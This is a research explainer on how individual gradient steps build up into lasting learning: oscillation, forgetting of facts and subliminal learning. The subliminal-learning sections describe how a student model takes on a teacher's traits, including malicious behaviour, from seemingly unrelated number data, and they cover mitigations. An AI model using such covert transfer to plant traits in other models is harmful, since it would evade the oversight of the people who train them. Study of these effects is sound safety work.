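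They tested the prediction on a vision transformer (an image model) trained with a learning rate of 0.01 on part of a photograph dataset. The largest curvature reached its limit of 200 at around step 2,900. After that, the central flow stayed close to the real weights, while the path predicted from the gradient alone drifted further away. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations, though their exact pattern looked erratic.

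Cohen and colleagues write that, at the edge of stability, a single update is "dominated by oscillations" and indicates the direction of travel only for the current step. They suggest that the smooth path could be considered the true training process, and the actual steps a noisy way to follow it that takes less compute. This supports looking for concepts in change accumulated over many steps. It also shows that cancelled movement can have a lasting effect, since the network would have reached different weights without the oscillations.

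The prediction becomes less accurate at large learning rates. In some networks, small errors from effects the formula leaves out build up over time, and sudden spikes in the loss can also make the prediction inaccurate. These last two problems are more common with cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use. Cohen and colleagues studied only training on the full dataset, and the most advanced optimizer they studied was Adam without momentum. No one can yet use a central flow to tell which part of a real language model's update will last.

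### Cancellation over whole epochs

Oscillation also appears over much longer stretches of training. Singh, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, saved a checkpoint after every epoch while training an image classifier on ImageNet for 90 epochs. At their batch size of 256, an epoch is about 5,000 steps. For much of the run, the net weight changes in consecutive epochs were more than 90 degrees apart, so each epoch partly reversed the one before.

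Obtuse angles don't necessarily mean that the network kept unlearning what it had just learned, since we would also expect them from noise around a slowly moving average. If the weights jitter randomly around a fixed point, successive changes between checkpoints have an average cosine of −0.5, or an angle of 120 degrees, because each checkpoint's random displacement is added to the change leading to it and subtracted from the change leading away. The angles became acute for a while after each cut in the learning rate, when the oscillations shrank.

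Singh and colleagues also report that the overall direction of the weights settled by about epoch 30, and that checkpoints of Pythia language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights pointed in similar directions throughout training. These comparisons measure weights from zero, so they include the starting weights that all checkpoints of the same model share. Two checkpoints can therefore have a high cosine similarity even if the updates between them had nothing in common. Singh and colleagues argue that in very wide networks, the weights must stay aligned with their starting values even when the network learns new features.

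A freezing experiment is more informative about late steps. Singh and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 160 epochs and, partway through, froze everything except its normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals and contained about 0.5% of the weights. Freezing at epoch 40 brought the final accuracy to within 2% of the full network's, and freezing at around epoch 80 to within 1%. When everything but the normalisation layers was frozen from the start, accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. Most weights could therefore skip their later updates with little loss of accuracy, although the normalisation layers may have learned to compensate.

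### Some oscillations are about recognisable features

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, found that the changes that later steps cancel are often meaningful. They trained an image classifier on the full dataset at every step and tracked its loss on each photograph. After a step, they picked out the photographs whose loss had risen or fallen the most and looked for what these had in common.

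Rosenfeld and Risteski use the term "opposing signals" for pairs of groups of examples where a training step that helps one group hurts the other. In one pair, the first group showed planes against a blue sky and the second showed other objects against a blue sky. One step made the network more likely to classify any image with sky as a plane, which helped the first group and hurt the second. The next step did the reverse. Other pairs involved wheels and headlights, which can belong to a car or a truck, and, in a language model, a colon followed by either "the" or a new line.

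They sorted the photographs into groups by eye and gave no formal definition of a feature, so they could have seen patterns that aren't there. But they also published unsorted samples from several networks, and a more controlled test supports their interpretation. When they showed a network a plain block of sky colour, its probability for "plane" rose and fell during training as they had predicted. The photographs in these groups also had unusually high curvature along the steepest direction of the whole loss, which links the oscillating features to the steep directions.

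With minibatches of 128 photographs, the paired groups still oscillated, but less regularly, because a batch might contain more of one group than the other. The effect also extended beyond extreme cases, with the loss going up on about half of all training examples at any given step.

The oscillations also changed what the network finally learned. When a step makes the network rely too heavily on sky, the loss rises on images of birds and other objects in front of it, so their gradients grow and the next steps reduce that reliance more strongly. The network's internal response to the sky-coloured block slowly weakened. In a second network, trained with steps too small to cause oscillations, the response to features of this kind kept growing.

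An observer who decoded one of these updates might correctly conclude that it pushed the network toward "sky means plane". The following step would push it back, and over hundreds of steps the network would come to rely on sky less. An update can therefore pass the reading test for an abstract feature and still mislead the observer about what the network learns over many steps.

The same example adds a condition to the view that a concept is a direction that recurs across many steps: to build up the concept, the steps must push the same way along that direction more often than not. The steep directions recur more reliably than almost any others, but the movement along them keeps changing sign.

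## How long does a fact learned in one step last?

Features such as a blue sky appear in almost every batch, so later steps keep adjusting how much a network relies on them. But a fact from a single document may never come up again, and if one step teaches it, thousands of later steps on unrelated text could erase it.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights from saved checkpoints, using the original data and optimizer state. They added 120 passages that GPT-4 had written about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so the facts could not have appeared in the earlier training data. Each batch had 2,048 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens, and each passage took up the start of one sequence.

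The models saw one set of 40 passages once, a second set of 40 ten times in the same words, and a third set of 40 ten times with a new paraphrase each time. The repeated exposures were 100 steps apart. The first altered batch contained at least 40 passages, so its gradient contained information about dozens of unrelated facts.

Each passage came with 15 probes, which are sentences with the last few words missing. The 1,800 probes tested three depths of learning:

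| Depth | Source of the sentence | Example ending |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Copied from the passage | "political reform under *Zorgon's leadership*" |
| Paraphrase | The same sentence reworded | "political transformation during *Zorgon's leadership*" |
| Composition | Combines several sentences | "a formal agreement termed *the Mars–Ganymede Pact*" |

### Measuring the gain and the loss

Chang and colleagues tracked ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the missing words. It kept rising for several steps after the exposure, because of momentum. With β₁ = 0.9, a batch's contribution shrinks to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 of its original size, after 50 steps. They therefore looked for the peak within 50 steps and defined two measures:

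immediate gain = ℓ at the peak − ℓ just before the exposure

retention after t steps = (ℓ at t steps after the last peak − ℓ before the first exposure) / (ℓ at the last peak − ℓ before the first exposure)

The immediate gain thus comes from one batch but takes more than one update to develop. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, saw the same delay when they inserted whole batches into the training of a newer OLMo model. The loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it.

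In the Mars experiment, the average log probability rose clearly after every exposure, then fell until the next one. The rise was largest for memorisation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for composition. Training on paraphrased passages almost closed the gap between memorisation and paraphrase. Verbatim repetition produced larger gains than training on paraphrases but faster forgetting, and the two methods had reached similar levels by step 2,000.

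The rise is clear even though the dilution calculation gave one passage in a batch of this size a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.02. That calculation assumed that other texts move the weights just as far along the passage's direction, but hardly any other text affects what a model predicts about the government of Mars. Averaging over 200 probes for each depth and schedule also removes much of the noise.

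### The forgetting curve

Retention fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps since the peak grew tenfold:

fall in retention between t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁)

Chang and colleagues call this decline a power law, but it is logarithmic, because it is a straight line against log t. For the 7B model, the decay constant a ranged from 0.14 to 0.26. It was usually lowest for the composition probes, but the line fitted those probes least well.

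The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its other estimates show that it must be 10. For memorisation after verbatim repetition, at the checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 and the gain would disappear at a log token count of 11.02. In base 10, that is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. In base e, it would be 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of one batch. The curve is therefore:

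retention after t steps ≈ 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000/t)

This leaves 60% of the gain after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the measurements covered only about 1,500 steps.

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with batches of 128 sequences. The table compares the two batch sizes at the same checkpoint, again with verbatim repetition.

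| Probes | a, batch of 2,048 | Steps until the gain is gone | a, batch of 128 | Steps until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0.25 | 25,000 | 0.31 | 10,800 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 23,000 | 0.29 | 11,800 |
| Composition | 0.20 | 50,000 | 0.26 | 11,300 |

With small batches, the immediate gain was larger, as we would expect when each passage makes up more of the batch, but it faded sooner. Smaller batches hurt composition the most. The difference is far greater when measured in tokens, because a small batch has a sixteenth as much text as a large one. The memorisation gain would last for 105 billion tokens with large batches and 2.8 billion with small ones. Chang and colleagues also reset the optimizer for the small-batch runs, so batch size may not explain the whole difference.

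The learning rate also affects how quickly a model forgets. Forgetting after verbatim repetition was slower at the last checkpoint, but this difference disappeared when all checkpoints used the same learning rate. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) likewise concludes that the falling learning rate is probably the main influence on how well a model remembers a batch.

### What remains of a single exposure

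These decay constants describe passages the model had seen ten times. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tested a single exposure more directly. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, with eight random seeds for each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a passage about a real subject, a similar passage about an invented subject, or random characters. In the fourth condition, they left the batch unchanged.

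The models learned the passage from one exposure and then gradually lost it. In a removal test of the blocking kind, Speck and Shepard found that skipping the exposure made no detectable difference to what the finished model knew about either prose passage. Their tests could have detected differences of 0.025 and 0.079 in log probability, or about 2.5% and 8% in probability. The altered row did leave the models with somewhat different final weights. The exposure came very early, however, so a later one might have left a trace.

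Part of the loss comes from AdamW's shrinking of the weights, known as weight decay. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, rewrite the final weights to show its effect:

final weights = c₀ × starting weights + c₁ × gradient step 1 + … + c_T × gradient step T

Each c is the product of (1 − learning rate × weight decay) over all later steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a step's direct contribution halves about every 23,000 steps. By this calculation, OLMo-7B's final weights contain almost no direct contribution from the gradient steps in the first 40% of training. Those steps still affected the final weights indirectly, by determining where later gradients were computed.

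Weight decay can't fully explain the forgetting, since the models forgot examples faster than it predicts and also forgot without it. Bordt and colleagues trained OLMo-7B on the questions and answers from four benchmarks, showing it each one four times, which raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. Another 25,000 steps of ordinary training removed 87% of that increase. The Mars curve reaches zero at about the same point, which somewhat supports the extrapolation, although the Mars experiment measured log probability rather than accuracy.

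### How often must a fact come back?

Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold from these curves. If the interval between a fact's appearances is longer than the time the model takes to lose the gain from one exposure, the gains don't accumulate, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains.

We can estimate how gains accumulate below the threshold. Suppose every exposure adds the same gain, each gain fades along the curve above, and the remaining amounts add up. Chang and colleagues did find that gains were roughly constant after the first exposure, which produced the largest one. Over a long run, the total settles at these levels:

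| Steps between exposures | Total just before the next exposure, in single gains |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 |
| 25,000 | 0 |

The first figure is probably too high, because gains must shrink as the probability approaches 1. The table suggests a fact needs to appear far more often than the threshold implies. At an interval of 10,000 steps, well below the threshold, the model keeps only about an eighth of one gain.

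Bordt and Pawelczyk's results are consistent with this. They paraphrased four of the invented passages 10,000 times each and adjusted how many paraphrases appeared in training so that the model's knowledge would rise steadily. This took about 6.5 million tokens per passage. If a paraphrase averages 500 tokens, the model saw each fact about 13,000 times in 100,000 steps, or once every eight steps. It then answered 25% of the questions correctly. The schedule wasn't designed to find the minimum number of exposures needed, but one exposure every eight steps is about 3,000 times as frequent as one every 25,000.

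How long a fact lasts also depends on how its repetitions are spaced. Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered benchmark questions best when the repetitions were spread evenly through training, even compared with repetitions concentrated near the end. *When to Review* (2026) applies a similar idea by scheduling reviews of examples the model retains poorly. These reviews recovered older knowledge that ordinary continued training had lost.

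Forgetting may not be the only cause of a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million weights learned almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Exposures to the same biography were only about 170 million tokens apart, a tenth of the shortest threshold that Chang and colleagues estimated for their larger models. Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity, since a small model can reduce its loss more by using its weights for web text.

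Neither account gives a strict rule about frequency. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned some facts mentioned ten or fewer times and forgot some mentioned more than a thousand times.

### Early steps may teach the lookup, not the fact

The effect of an exposure also depends on what the model can already do. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies. The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time before they began to learn facts about individuals.

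During this plateau, the attention layers were developing a way to look up a fact from a person's name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared. They conclude that the finished model doesn't retain data from before the end of the plateau. So an early training step on someone's biography can help build a general lookup procedure even though the model loses the facts about that person.

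The general procedure also lasted longer than the individual facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a simpler experiment suggested that the damage was in the feed-forward layers, where the model stores individual facts.

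Researchers disagree about whether learning new facts gets easier as training continues. Chang and colleagues found no improvement in the immediate gain at later checkpoints, although the 7B model gained more than the 1B model. Zucchet and colleagues found that new individuals became easier to learn, while *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* reports that new knowledge became harder to learn.

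### A higher probability is not yet knowledge

Chang and colleagues measured probabilities and did not test whether the models could produce the facts in their own answers. Later work shows that the two can differ widely. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that one gradient step on a fact left recall at 0.03. Twenty passes produced perfect verbatim recall, but recall on a rephrased question was only 0.50.

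*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on twenty facts in sequence. In 54 cases, the model eventually failed every test question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, but it retained a median of 69% of the original increase in the statement's log probability. A forgetting curve based on log probability can therefore make a fact look much better preserved than it is. One training step contains measurable information about a fact, but a model usually needs many exposures before it can use that information to answer a question.

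### From facts to concepts

The composition probes come closest to testing whether one exposure teaches something general. The probability rose on these probes after a single exposure, but part of the rise may have occurred because training on the passage made names such as "Ganymede" more likely in any sentence about space or diplomacy. None of the three kinds of probe can distinguish this effect from the model combining facts.

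Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) show in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* that such spreading is common. After a model learned a text linking joy with the colour vermilion, it also became more likely to describe polluted water and sand as vermilion. Across 1,320 texts, this "priming" was strongest when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training. Three exposures, 20 steps apart, were enough to show the pattern, though each batch had only eight examples.

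Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced priming in Google's PaLM 2 model by a median of 96%, but the model still retained the text. An update can therefore affect many contexts without containing a useful generalisation, and much of that effect can depend on a small share of the weights.

Gu and colleagues' other experiment tested something closer to an abstract skill. They trained models to calculate the slope between two points, with new random coordinates in every example so that memorising answers would help little. The models again learned almost nothing until the examples made up a large enough share of the data. This supports the idea that repetition matters for general skills, but the experiment didn't measure what a single step contributed.

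Many abstract concepts appear in training data much more often than any single fact. When a model trains on German text, nearly every batch contains examples of grammatical gender, so the gain from one step has almost no time to fade before the next step adds to it.

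## How can a push too weak to notice in one step become a trait?

A concept that appears in nearly every batch can build up from very small pushes, as long as most of them point the same way. Subliminal learning is an extreme case, in which a student language model acquires a trait of a teacher model by training on data with no apparent connection to the trait.

Alex Cloud and co-workers first reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. In their best-known experiment, the experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it continue short lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls. After fine-tuning, it names the owl as its favourite animal much more often. Liu, Dong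 and colleagues repeated this with a Qwen model of 7 billion weights (*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, 2026). The share of owl answers rose from 1.1% to an average of 30.7%, though it varied widely between runs.

Part of the signal can simply be which numbers the teacher uses most often. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw, weighted by how often the biased teacher had used each number at the start of a reply. Small Pythia students trained on these lists still acquired 40–92% of the usual preference, and OLMo students acquired 5–36%. No one could detect a slight excess of certain numbers in a single list, but it affects the whole dataset.

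### Why the first step points towards the teacher

Cloud and co-workers also proved a theorem about the student's first step, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a compact version. Let Δ be the teacher's weight change, measured from the starting weights it shares with the student. If Δ is small, it changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how fast each output changes with each weight. The student trains to match those outputs. If its loss is half the squared difference, its first gradient is −JᵀJΔ, so with learning rate η:

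first student step ≈ η JᵀJΔ

To compare this step with the teacher's change, we take their inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It is positive when two directions broadly agree:

Δ · (first student step) ≈ η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η |JΔ|²

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student has to match. The argument holds even if those outputs are unrelated to the trait.

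A student can satisfy the theorem and still move away from a particular trait. In the grocery model, suppose the teacher lowers the apple price by 1 and raises the pear price by 2, and the student sees only the teacher's total bill for one apple and one pear. That bill has risen by 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the student raises both prices by 0.1. The inner product of the student's change with the teacher's is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive, as the theorem requires. But the student's apple price has gone up, so if the trait is cheap apples, the student has moved away from it.

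The student's first step therefore agrees with the teacher's change as a whole, but not necessarily with each trait in it. If the teacher took a single small gradient step on the trait, a small enough first step by the student can't make the student worse at it. In practice, both teachers and students train for many steps. As the student's weights move, J changes, and the remaining difference between student and teacher may point in a new direction. Zhang and Chen stress that the theorem doesn't guarantee alignment at these later steps. In their small image classifiers, students did better as the teacher moved further from the starting weights, up to a point, and then did worse.

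They also tested what happens when the student's outputs reveal little of the teacher's change. The teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, while the student learned to match the teacher's outputs only for handwritten digits. A narrow network acquired about 41% of the teacher's confusion, and convolutional networks acquired almost none.

### Learning digits from noise

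Cloud and co-workers had also produced subliminal learning in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. It then classifies real digits better than chance.

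Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain how this can happen. The digit outputs and the auxiliary outputs have separate final weights but share all the earlier layers, so training on one set also changes the other. In the simplest case, the teacher takes one step on one digit and the student takes one step on one noise image. The student's outputs for that digit then change by:

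change in digit outputs ≈ constant × MMᵀ × (correction towards the right label)

The matrix M describes how strongly the shared layers link the noise image and the digit. Multiplying by MMᵀ can weaken or rotate the correction but can't reverse it, again because the relevant product is a squared length, which can't be negative. The rank of M is at most the number of auxiliary outputs, so a network with three of them can pass on at most three independent corrections from one noise image. When the teacher trains for many steps, the formula gains terms from all its other digits, and these terms can be positive or negative. Li and colleagues argue that a helpful component persists, but the strict one-step guarantee no longer holds.

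Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured what happens at the later steps. Their network had two hidden layers, ten digit outputs and three auxiliary outputs, with about 270,000 weights. The student trained with Adam on 60,000 noise images in batches of 1,024. Five passes through the images took about 295 steps. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

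At every step, they compared the student's actual training gradient, which came from the auxiliary outputs on noise, with the trait gradient, which would have improved its digit classification. They computed the trait gradient from 10,000 labelled digits that neither network had trained on. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075. The students still reached an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The students improved fastest early in training, when the alignment was also highest.

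In a second set of runs, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of the training gradient that lay along the trait gradient whenever the cosine between the two was positive. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, the level of guessing. The students still matched the auxiliary outputs just as well, because the removed part, with a cosine of 0.0075, made up less than 0.01% of the gradient's squared length.

This is a removal test of the blocking kind, and the result is what we would expect if the trait came from a push that recurs across many steps. It also meets part of the specificity test, because the intervention left the student's own task intact. However, Kitkana and Arora left the training gradient unchanged on steps where it opposed the trait, so the remaining pushes all either worked against the trait or were neutral. This may explain why the students' loss on digits rose during training. Removing the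 component at every step would show more cleanly whether the aligned part was necessary. Kitkana and Arora also recalculated the trait gradient throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show that the trait corresponds to one fixed direction in the weights.

Kitkana and Arora also tested liminal training, a mitigation that other researchers had reported to work in small language models. It adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. The penalty is at full strength during the first pass through the data, then fades to zero. It reduced the alignment early on, but this mostly delayed the trait, as the students caught up when the penalty faded and reached 49% accuracy.

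### How weak pushes add up

A simple calculation shows how such a small alignment can matter. Suppose every step has the same length and a cosine of c with a fixed trait direction, and that the rest of each step points in a random direction, independent of the others. After T steps, the movement along the trait direction is cT step lengths. The random parts partly cancel, so they add up to only about √T. The total change then has this cosine with the trait direction:

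cosine after T steps ≈ 1/√(1 + 1/(c²T)) ≈ c√T while c√T is small

This has the same form as the gradient noise formula, with steps in place of examples. The table uses c = 0.0075.

| Steps | Movement along the trait | Random movement | Cosine of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0075 | 1 | 0.0075 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 3.2 | 0.02 |
| 295 | 2.2 | 17 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 32 | 0.23 |
| 18,000 | 135 | 134 | 0.71 |

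By this estimate, the total weight change in the digit experiment would have a cosine of only 0.13 with the trait direction, and the cosine would take about 18,000 steps to reach 0.7. Yet the students could classify most digits after 295 steps. A trait can therefore appear in behaviour while movement along its direction is still a small part of the total weight change. Behaviour depends on how far the weights have moved along the trait direction, and much of the movement in other directions may hardly affect digit classification.

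The measurements also show how hard the trait would be to detect in a single step. If the cosines followed a bell curve, a mean of 0.0075 with 78% of values above zero would imply a spread of about 0.01, which is larger than the mean. Someone who knew the trait gradient and checked one step would get the sign right 78% of the time. Averaging ten independent steps would raise this to about 99%.

The calculation rests on strong simplifications. It ignores changes in the trait gradient during training, the higher alignment in early steps, and Adam, which changes the direction of each update. The assumption that steps are independent probably matters most. Much of each step's movement unrelated to the trait helps the student match the auxiliary outputs, and this movement also recurs across steps. If every step were identical, the cosine would stay at 0.0075 however long training lasted. If the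 unrelated parts oscillated, as steps in steep directions do, they would cancel faster than random ones and the cosine would rise sooner.

### A direction that grows during fine-tuning

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tracked this build-up in the activations of language models. They measured how an instruction to love cats changed the teacher's activations, and averaged the change over many prompts. The result is a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its activations. They also measured how fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers changed the student's activations. Over the first 1,000 steps, this change became steadily more similar to the teacher's vector. In students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

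They also tested whether this direction caused the trait. In a production test on activations, adding the student's vector to the original model made it favour cats without any fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activity along that direction to its original level removed more than half of the preference. Students acquired almost none of the trait when trained on numbers the teacher wrote with its own vector deleted. For cats, the vector did not reproduce the full effect of fine-tuning, so something else must also contribute.

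Students learned to imitate even random steering vectors, but the random vectors had no visible effect on the students' preferences. Across 16 animals, the traits that transferred best were usually those whose vector could already change the original model's answers. As with BERT and gender, training seems to have strengthened a concept that the model already represented.

Blank and colleagues averaged the gradient at the start of training over 1,024 cat-influenced prompts and subtracted the result from the same average for ordinary numbers. The difference had a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector.

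Liu and colleagues compared single steps with longer training more directly. For each number list, they calculated a "preference gap", which is how much more likely the model was to produce the list under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. The gap is never negative on average, because the teacher wrote the lists under the biased instruction. They then measured how far one training step on each list moved the model towards the trait. Across two models and two traits, the correlation between this movement and the preference gap was only 0.05 to 0.27. They also sorted the lists into ten groups by preference gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was then 0.77 to 0.85.

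The comparison overstates the role of accumulation because the first correlation is across individual lists and the second is across averages of many lists. Averaging alone makes a weak relationship look much stronger. If 1,000 lists had a correlation of 0.1 and we sorted them into ten groups of 100, we would expect the group averages to have a correlation of about 0.7 without any further training. A fairer test would also group the one-step effects. Still, training averages over many examples, so a weak relationship across single lists is enough to produce a trait.

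Their experiments limiting the movement are more convincing. They added a penalty that took effect only when the model's answers to a set of test questions drifted too far along the trait direction. In the Qwen model, the penalty cut owl answers from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. When the teacher was told to behave maliciously, the penalty cut the student's harmful answers from 29.5% to 6.4%. Correcting each proposed update to keep the drift within limits also reduced transfer in all four cases where ordinary fine-tuning had produced it. This is close to Kitkana and Arora's experiment, but in models with billions of weights.

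Early movement towards a trait doesn't always last. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma students on numbers generated by teachers with a preference for owls. By step 500, the students had moved towards that preference whether the teacher was Qwen, Llama or Gemma. Those with a Gemma teacher kept moving towards it and eventually named owls in 29% of answers, but those with a Qwen or Llama teacher ended up further from it than they started. Movement at step 500 therefore didn't reliably predict the final trait.

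### Does the signal need Adam?

Blank and colleagues found that the optimizer could determine whether the trait appeared. Students trained with Adam acquired the preference, while those trained with plain SGD reached a similarly low loss on the numbers but didn't acquire it. A few of the trained weights had much larger gradients than the rest and dominated the SGD updates.

Suppose one weight's gradient alternates between +100 and −100, while 10,000 other weights, which all contribute to the trait, have gradients that stay at 0.1. The first weight accounts for 99% of an SGD step's squared length, so the step has a cosine of about 0.1 with the trait direction. Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, so every weight moves about equally far and the cosine is almost 1. In a real network, the small gradients are noisy too, so the improvement would be much smaller.

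To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues ran SGD with a separate learning rate for each weight, copied from an earlier Adam run. This restored the transfer. The transfer also returned when they froze the tenth of the weights with the smallest learning rates, which have the largest gradients, and gave all the others the same rate. Keeping the large gradients from dominating was therefore enough to restore it. Kitkana and Arora measured raw gradients but trained with Adam, so their cosine of 0.0075 may be a poor estimate of how well the actual updates aligned with the trait.

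Other results contradict the claim that subliminal learning requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Cloud and colleagues found a subliminal effect in small networks after a single step of SGD, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge. So the push is not always too weak to detect in one step, although a small network with auxiliary outputs differs greatly from a language model trained on sampled numbers. In language models, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer with tuned SGD, which Blank and colleagues could not replicate. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with SGD in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, using a much higher learning rate than for Adam.

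Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained students with SGD for 4,500 steps and varied how many distinct number lists the training data contained. The students acquired the trait from 100,000 lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times, although students trained with Adam on that smaller set, with the same repetition, did acquire it. Adam therefore seems to make a weak signal easier to accumulate from limited data, but it isn't strictly necessary.

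### New examples matter more than extra steps

Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions the weight change can have. In their experiments, the trait was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

Feng and colleagues traced the first result to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the trait best. With 25,800 number lists, a student with rank-1 matrices named cats as its favourite in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transmitted the trait strongly.

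Repeating a small dataset was much less effective than using a larger one. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 lists for 40 passes. The students memorised the lists within a few passes, and their preference for cats kept rising slowly. At higher ranks, this preference still ended up below the level that 25,800 different lists produced in two passes.

Feng and colleagues suggest that with more examples, learning the teacher's general tendency becomes simpler than memorising every list. The drift calculation points to a related explanation, in which each list pushes the student slightly towards the trait and much more strongly towards its own numbers. New lists have different numbers, so the pushes towards those numbers partly cancel, while a repeated list pushes towards the same numbers each time. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a weak signal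 will accumulate.

The resulting trait can appear mainly when the prompt includes the instruction used in training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model using its default instruction, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. In one setting, the student named wolves in 50% of answers with the instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Activating the LoRA matrices only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. An experimenter who tested the weight change without that instruction might miss the trait.

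Tang and colleagues found detectable transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and even architectures, though it was usually far weaker than between models that started the same. Among Pythia runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control, the median rise in the target animal's probability was 35 percentage points when teacher and student started as the same model. It was less than 1 point when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. The one-step theorem can't explain transfer between models with different starting weights, but it fits the large advantage of starting from the same model.

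### From numbers to pictures

If a student learns a concept and not just a habit of answering "cat", the effect should extend beyond text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) took a model that handles both text and images and trained it only on number lists. They then measured whether its internal representation of unrelated pictures had moved towards its representation of pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. A shift of 100% would mean it had moved the full distance from pictures of other things in the same category to pictures of the favourite.

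The representation moved in the expected direction in 53 of 56 students. For animals and colours, the average shift grew from 0.81% with 10,000 number lists to 5.44% with 100,000. Adding the average change in the student's text activations to the original model produced an even larger shift, which agrees with the steering-vector account. An image generator also drew more cats when it used the cat student to interpret its prompts. The share of cats rose by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature".

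The students often acquired the topic without the teacher's attitude towards it. When the teacher had been told to hate cats, its students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%). For owls and the colour crimson, the teacher's attitude affected the students' answers but not the shift in their image representations. Training on the numbers may therefore accumulate something closer to "cats" than to "loving cats".

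Amjith and colleagues also identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights. They used a "weight lens", which projects the total LoRA change onto the model's vocabulary, much as the logit lens does for activations. It worked even for colours and art styles that never appeared in the generated pictures. So the total change passes the reading test, even though no one could have found the concept in any one of the number lists.

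## Is the total weight change just the first step made longer?

Amjith and colleagues could identify a student's trait from its total weight change, although no single number list revealed it. The first update might still have pointed in almost the same direction as the total, with later updates only making the change larger. If so, it would hardly matter whether we located a concept in the first step or in the total, because the total would be roughly a multiple of the first step.

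### Adding and subtracting total changes

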